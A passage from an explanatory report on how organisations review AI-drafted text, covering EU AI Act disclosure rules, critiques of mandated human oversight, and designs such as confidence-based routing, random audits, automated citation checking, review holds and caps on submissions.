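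Most of the drafting tools discussed so far are not high-risk under the act. A scribe would be high-risk if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Article 14 was due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so the article doesn't yet bind the makers of scribes.

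Article 50(4) is more relevant to newsrooms and has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

Publishers who fear that a label will put readers off have a reason to choose human review instead and make it as light as possible, and Article 50(4) sets no minimum. Personalised news is even harder to review. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that approving an original report doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the versions an AI system makes from it, and that nobody can review each of "a thousand versions". The paper recommends linking each version to a reviewed original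 and checking the essential facts. It isn't obvious whether that would count as human review under Article 50(4).

### Does a required reviewer make a system safer?

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviews evidence that people are bad at this, often deferring to wrong advice and overriding correct advice.

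If he is correct, a rule that requires oversight has two harmful effects. It makes a flawed system easier to adopt, since an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person in charge. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame that person when the system fails. Researchers call someone in this position a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the organisation by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the passengers by crumpling.

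The newsroom study found signs of the same problem. One journalist said that reporters "own our stories", but participants said they had limited capacity to verify them. The paper argues that responsibility should extend to the people who require staff to use AI, who configure the systems and who set the conditions for review.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. For a hospital buying an AI scribe, suitable evidence might come from planting errors in draft notes and measuring how many its own clinicians catch under their normal workload.

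The reply is that a named reviewer has a reason to check, and that an injured person needs someone to hold responsible. If no individual signs a brief, everyone involved can assume that someone else looked up the cases. Huang and colleagues' model of the worker and the institution supports the first point, because a worker who bears more of the loss from an error gains more by finding it.

Doctors seem to respond to personal liability. Derksen and colleagues asked 136 GPs who had given up AI scribes for their reasons, and 28% cited medicolegal and liability issues. Only 9% cited official requests to stop, although NHS England had written to GPs in June 2025 telling them not to use products that failed its standards. But these GPs responded by abandoning the tool, so the survey doesn't show that liability makes the remaining users check its output more carefully.

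The Mississippi case gives some support to both sides. Four lawyers put their names to briefs and none looked up the cited cases, so being responsible for the briefs was not enough to make them check. But the judge knew whom to penalise, and any of the four could have identified the invented cases within minutes.

That last fact separates the lawyers from the people Green is worried about. Blaming a reviewer is reasonable when the reviewer had the time, information and authority to find the error and stop the draft. A lawyer with a case-law database and a day to spare has all three. A GP with 28 notes to sign and no recording to consult may not, and the signature would then mostly serve to assign blame. To address this, a rule could keep the clinician's signature and also make the clinic liable if it leaves too little time for review. None of the rules described here requires an organisation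 to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

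## Trials and simulations of designs that combine both

An organisation that can't check every draft carefully can still check some drafts, or check every draft for one kind of error. Each way of doing this lets different errors through:

| Design | Errors it leaves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send only risky drafts to a person | Confident mistakes | Simulations and replays of stored answers |
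| Audit a random sample after release | Errors outside the sample | Long use in benefit payments |
| Check by machine what can be looked up | Real sources that don't support the claim | Planted-error tests, some use |
| Hold each draft briefly | Errors that nobody finds in time | Calculation |
| Cap the drafts admitted to review | Errors that reviewers miss | Theory, with simpler limits in use |

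### Sending only risky drafts to a person

In the usual version, the AI system states how confident it is in each draft. The organisation releases drafts above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Let c be the share it releases unread, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of the others that are right after review. The share of all drafts that are right is then

c·a + (1 − c)·h

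If the organisation releases 70% of drafts unread with 95% of them right, and reviewers get 80% of the rest right, then 90.5% of all drafts are right. Out of 1,000 drafts, 35 go out wrong and unread, and 60 are wrong after review.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would therefore have about a third more answers to review.

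These results come from replaying stored answers with an assumed success rate for the human reviewers, not from a working hospital. A 76% target also allows almost one wrong answer in four.

Routing saves little human review when the drafting system is weak. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorted a model's answers to financial questions into three tiers. The top tier held 30% of the answers and was 95.3% accurate, while the bottom tier held 59% and was 12.1% accurate. To reach 95% accuracy overall, people would still have had to review 78–79% of outputs.

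*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking drafts by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much the error matters and how long the check takes, because the riskiest draft isn't always the one most worth reading. The break-even rule implies much the same ranking, since a check is worth q·s·(L − r). In a simulation where reviewers could read 20% of the drafts, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of wrong answers reaching users. It did better on a second measure, but that measure relies on the paper's assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on.

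### The cost of checking in regulated firms

Stated confidence is also central to Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (2026), which argues that an AI tool's value depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output people must still check. Ahuja tested four models in three set-ups on six financial services tasks, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling an account balance, and ran each of the 72 combinations three times.

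Of these, 57 passed a demonstration, which required one correct run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard for daily use: 99% accuracy, the same output every time, quotations that exist in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Ahuja then calculated how much output a person would have to check to keep wrong items below 1%:

| Set-up | Share to check | Combinations that stayed below 1% | Time per run |
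|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own answer | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The middle row is the best evidence for Ahuja's argument, because checking fell by half even though accuracy was slightly lower than with the plain set-up (94.8% against 96.2%). But Ahuja concedes that accuracy played a part in 22 of the 25 cases where a combination passed the demonstration but failed the stricter standard. The results therefore show that the amount of checking matters as well as accuracy, but not that it matters more.

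The 100% figure also follows from the method, which lets reviewers skip an item only if the tool's output gives it a high confidence rating. A real firm could instead decide which items to skip based on the type of task. Every model extracted fund terms perfectly, while accuracy in reconciling balances averaged about 80%.

Ahuja considers the self-check a poor choice because it takes 2.3 times as long as a plain answer and breaks the 1% limit more often than the middle set-up. But it breaks the limit in only one more of the 20 combinations, and 10 more seconds of computing would hardly matter if they saved a person a few minutes.

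Ahuja's distinction between tasks is more useful. A person can compare an extracted fee with the document in seconds, so the tool saves time even if someone checks every output. Checking a difficult judgement can take nearly as long as making it, in which case a tool that needs full review saves almost no time.

### Marking doubtful passages

A tool can also mark the doubtful passages in a draft, so that a reviewer reads the whole text but looks harder at those passages. In the Accenture experiment, coloured highlights tripled the share of omissions people found. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested marks on machine translations, which 24 professional translators edited in the main task. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number.

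Translators who saw marks edited 16–20% more of the serious errors than those who saw none. Most translators nevertheless thought the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction, so a manager who relied only on their opinions would probably have removed a useful feature. No kind of marking made translators consistently faster.

The gain is uncertain because only three translators worked with each kind of marking in each language. Those translating into Italian edited more than twice as much text with marks as without, while those translating into Dutch edited a third less.

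The effect of the marks depends on what they are based on. In an experiment with 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found no benefit from marking the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities. Marks on code that a second model predicted programmers would change attracted more edits. In Sarti and colleagues' study, by contrast, marks based on the translation model's own uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors. That study used a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, which compared the model's probabilities over ten slightly altered runs.

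Errors in unmarked passages are a serious risk in summaries of long documents, because the confidence Ahuja's models stated in their summaries identified wrong statements barely better than chance.

### Why flags need ordinary review as well

A flagging tool can find only errors that leave a trace in the material it reads. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the consequences of this limit for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. Caseworkers make the decisions, and reviewers can correct mistakes before the state pays. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%.

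| Review before payment | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Cases that a statistical model rates as risky | 25 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 |

An AI tool can flag wages that a caseworker mistyped from a pay slip by comparing the two numbers, but it has nothing to flag when an applicant never mentions a second job and the documents all agree. An ordinary reviewer searches a whole category, such as earned income, whether or not anything looks wrong. The simulation assumes that each search has a 50% chance of correcting every error in the category, including undisclosed income. Adding ordinary review can therefore correct errors that better flagging could not catch.

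That 50% success rate is also the weakest part of the simulation. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file may be no better than software at finding a job the file doesn't mention. Chohlas-Wood tested higher rates for ordinary review but no lower ones. If reviewers rarely find undisclosed income, the second design loses much of its advantage.

In the combined design, reviewers check only the flagged items in a case, so if the tool flags a wrong rent figure, nobody looks for an undisclosed job. This is partly why the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, but the combined review eliminated only 55%. A variant that also searches the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, usually at a higher cost.

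Risk-based review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined design. This result depends on the assumption that a flag takes 5 minutes to check and leads to a correction 80% of the time when the error is real. Chohlas-Wood did not use an AI tool, but generated the flags from errors already on record, assuming that a tool would detect 80% of the visible ones. With these two 80% rates, flags would correct at most 64% of visible errors.

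### Auditing a random sample after release

The simulation could use recorded errors because each state audits a random sample of households receiving SNAP benefits every month. Auditors reread the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find income that the original file left out. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's error rate.

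A random audit estimates how many errors were missed, but it corrects only those in the sample. It is mainly useful for detecting changes in the error rate.

Suppose a newsroom releases 200 AI summaries a day and 1% contain an error. The supplier then updates the AI system, and the error rate rises to 3%. The newsroom wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

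The newsroom needs a sample of about 262 summaries, according to the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors in a random sample. That sample would contain an average of 2.6 errors at the old rate and 7.9 at the new one. If the newsroom raises the alarm at six or more errors, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the rise.

If auditors read 10 summaries a day, they need 26 days to finish the sample. By then the newsroom has released about 5,200 summaries, 156 of them faulty, and the auditors have seen about eight of the faulty ones. Someone has to go back through the earlier summaries to repair the rest. Auditing 50 a day would shorten the wait to about five days.

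The required sample hardly depends on how much the organisation releases, so audits suit large organisations better. A law firm that files ten briefs a month would need more than two years to collect 262 briefs. If the auditors find only half of the errors, the sample has to be about twice as large. Justifying an end to all checking is a separate task, and in Lijo's example it required 352 audits without an error.

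Physicians assessed 356 notes in the Davis pilot, which Taylor describes. That would have been enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% if the notes had been chosen at random.

### Checking by machine what can be looked up

Software can check every draft for some errors, such as citations of works that don't exist, so an organisation doesn't need to sample drafts for them. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 academic references, 33 of which were invented or had faults such as a wrong author.

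| Checker | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. If 10 out of 1,000 references were faulty, it would flag about 500 sound ones along with the faulty ones, so a person would still have to look up half the list. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless on this test. HalRef is built for papers in one conference's layout, which may explain the result.

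With so many false alarms, a checker should send the references it flags to a person rather than reject them. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends this for student dissertations because a real source may be missing from the databases.

Court citations have the same problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from briefs and had AI systems look for them using CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, caught 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. Of 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up didn't find, GPT-5 flagged 25% as false and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

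All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. Wrong page references were the hardest errors to find, and GPT-5 found 53% of them. The free database often lacks page numbers, so the model sometimes had no way to check these references. The systems also found more than ten real citation mistakes that lawyers had made before AI drafting existed.

Models can miss a wrong citation even when they have the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the lawyer's claim. They detected 93–100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case, but when Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they detected 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on the right topic. Telling them to verify support on the cited page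 helped, but also made them flag more sound citations.

The models in both legal tests are older than today's best, so current detection rates are probably higher. The pattern still matters because courts now report more false statements about real cases, which a checker that confirms only that a case exists would miss.

A mechanical check is safest when it covers everything. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer caught 8 of 25 faulty briefs when it could look up one figure in each, 12 with three look-ups and all 25 with nine.

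Some results come from actual use. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026 and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them, according to Badalova and Mayr. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a scan by the company GPTZero of 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero found 100 invented citations in more than fifty papers, although three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. These cases show that software can find errors that expert readers missed, but they do not show how many errors the software missed.

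### Holding a draft briefly

An organisation can also limit how long each draft waits for review, for example to 30 minutes. The draft goes out as soon as an editor approves it, but the editor holds it back if they find an error. If nobody has read it when the time runs out, it goes out anyway and the editor reads it later. Email programs with an "undo send" button use a very short version of this design.

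The queue example from earlier gives an idea of how this would work. An editor reads drafts in order and takes 6 minutes on average, with review times that vary exponentially. The share checked before the 30 minutes run out depends heavily on the workload:

| Drafts per hour | Checked before release | Checked after release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 8% |
| 8 | 63% | 37% |
| 9 | 39% | 61% |

No draft waits more than half an hour, while the average wait with the plain gate is 54 minutes at 9 drafts an hour. But more errors reach readers during busy periods, when mistakes may also be more common.

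These figures were calculated, not measured in a trial. Microsoft's filter similarly releases the chatbot's reply unfiltered when it can't finish in time. ACL's check of final papers, done between acceptance and publication, is a much longer version of the hold. A person or a program has to examine the draft during a hold, because readers can't report errors in text they haven't seen.

### Capping the drafts admitted to review

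When drafts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, an institution can limit how many enter the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a theoretical design for such a limit at patent offices, journals and other bodies that accept submissions from anyone.

Better AI doesn't necessarily solve their problem. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency, while better screening halves the error rate. If the agency used to make 20 harmful approvals among 1,000 applications, it now makes 30 among 3,000. It also approves many more sound applications, so the public may still be better off. But Naito argues that where errors can do severe harm, what matters is the absolute number of failures.

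The design never judges whether a submission is correct. It has three steps:

1. **Score.** Software counts features such as claims, pages and references, and divides each count by the usual number in that field. It treats results below 1 as 1 and multiplies them together. An application with twice the usual number of all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Institutions can give some features more weight.
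2. **Route.** A submission goes straight to the review queue if its score is below a threshold and the submitter is within a personal allowance. Any other submission costs the submitter time. In Naito's illustration, that means two hours of waiting in an office, multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold.
3. **Cap.** Reviewers work for a fixed total, such as 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished submissions over to the next week.

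Naito includes the waiting room only to prove that such a rule is possible and doesn't recommend it. The waiting room would be especially hard on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

An institution that only adds reviewers will eventually have more work than it can review if the work grows by a constant percentage each year and reviewing capacity grows by a constant amount. At 30% annual growth in work, doubling the initial capacity postpones this by 2.6 years if capacity doesn't grow afterwards.

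The second proposition guarantees that reviewers never work beyond the cap, even if the score is a very poor estimate of how long submissions take to review. It doesn't guarantee a short queue, because the backlog grows without limit if the admitted work exceeds the cap on average. If demand keeps growing by a constant percentage, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting a smaller and smaller share of submissions.

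Neither proposition guarantees that reviewers find errors, and the cap only gives them time to look. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, suggests that this time matters. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito also simulated the design with 100,000 sets of assumed values. Combining a limit on submissions with the score postponed overload by a median of three years, compared with adding reviewers alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get round the score within about six years. Naito thinks they might learn to do so in only one or two years, by having AI rewrite a long application to fit the limits. The limit on the number of submissions is harder to evade, as long as the institution verifies who is submitting.

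Simpler limits already exist. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office charges for every claim beyond the fifteenth, and applicants responded to higher fees in 2008 by filing fewer claims. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. These cases don't show whether limits helped reviewers catch more errors.

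A hospital or newsroom controls how many drafts its own AI system writes and can stop the system when reviewers run out of time for the day, so it doesn't need a score or a waiting room.
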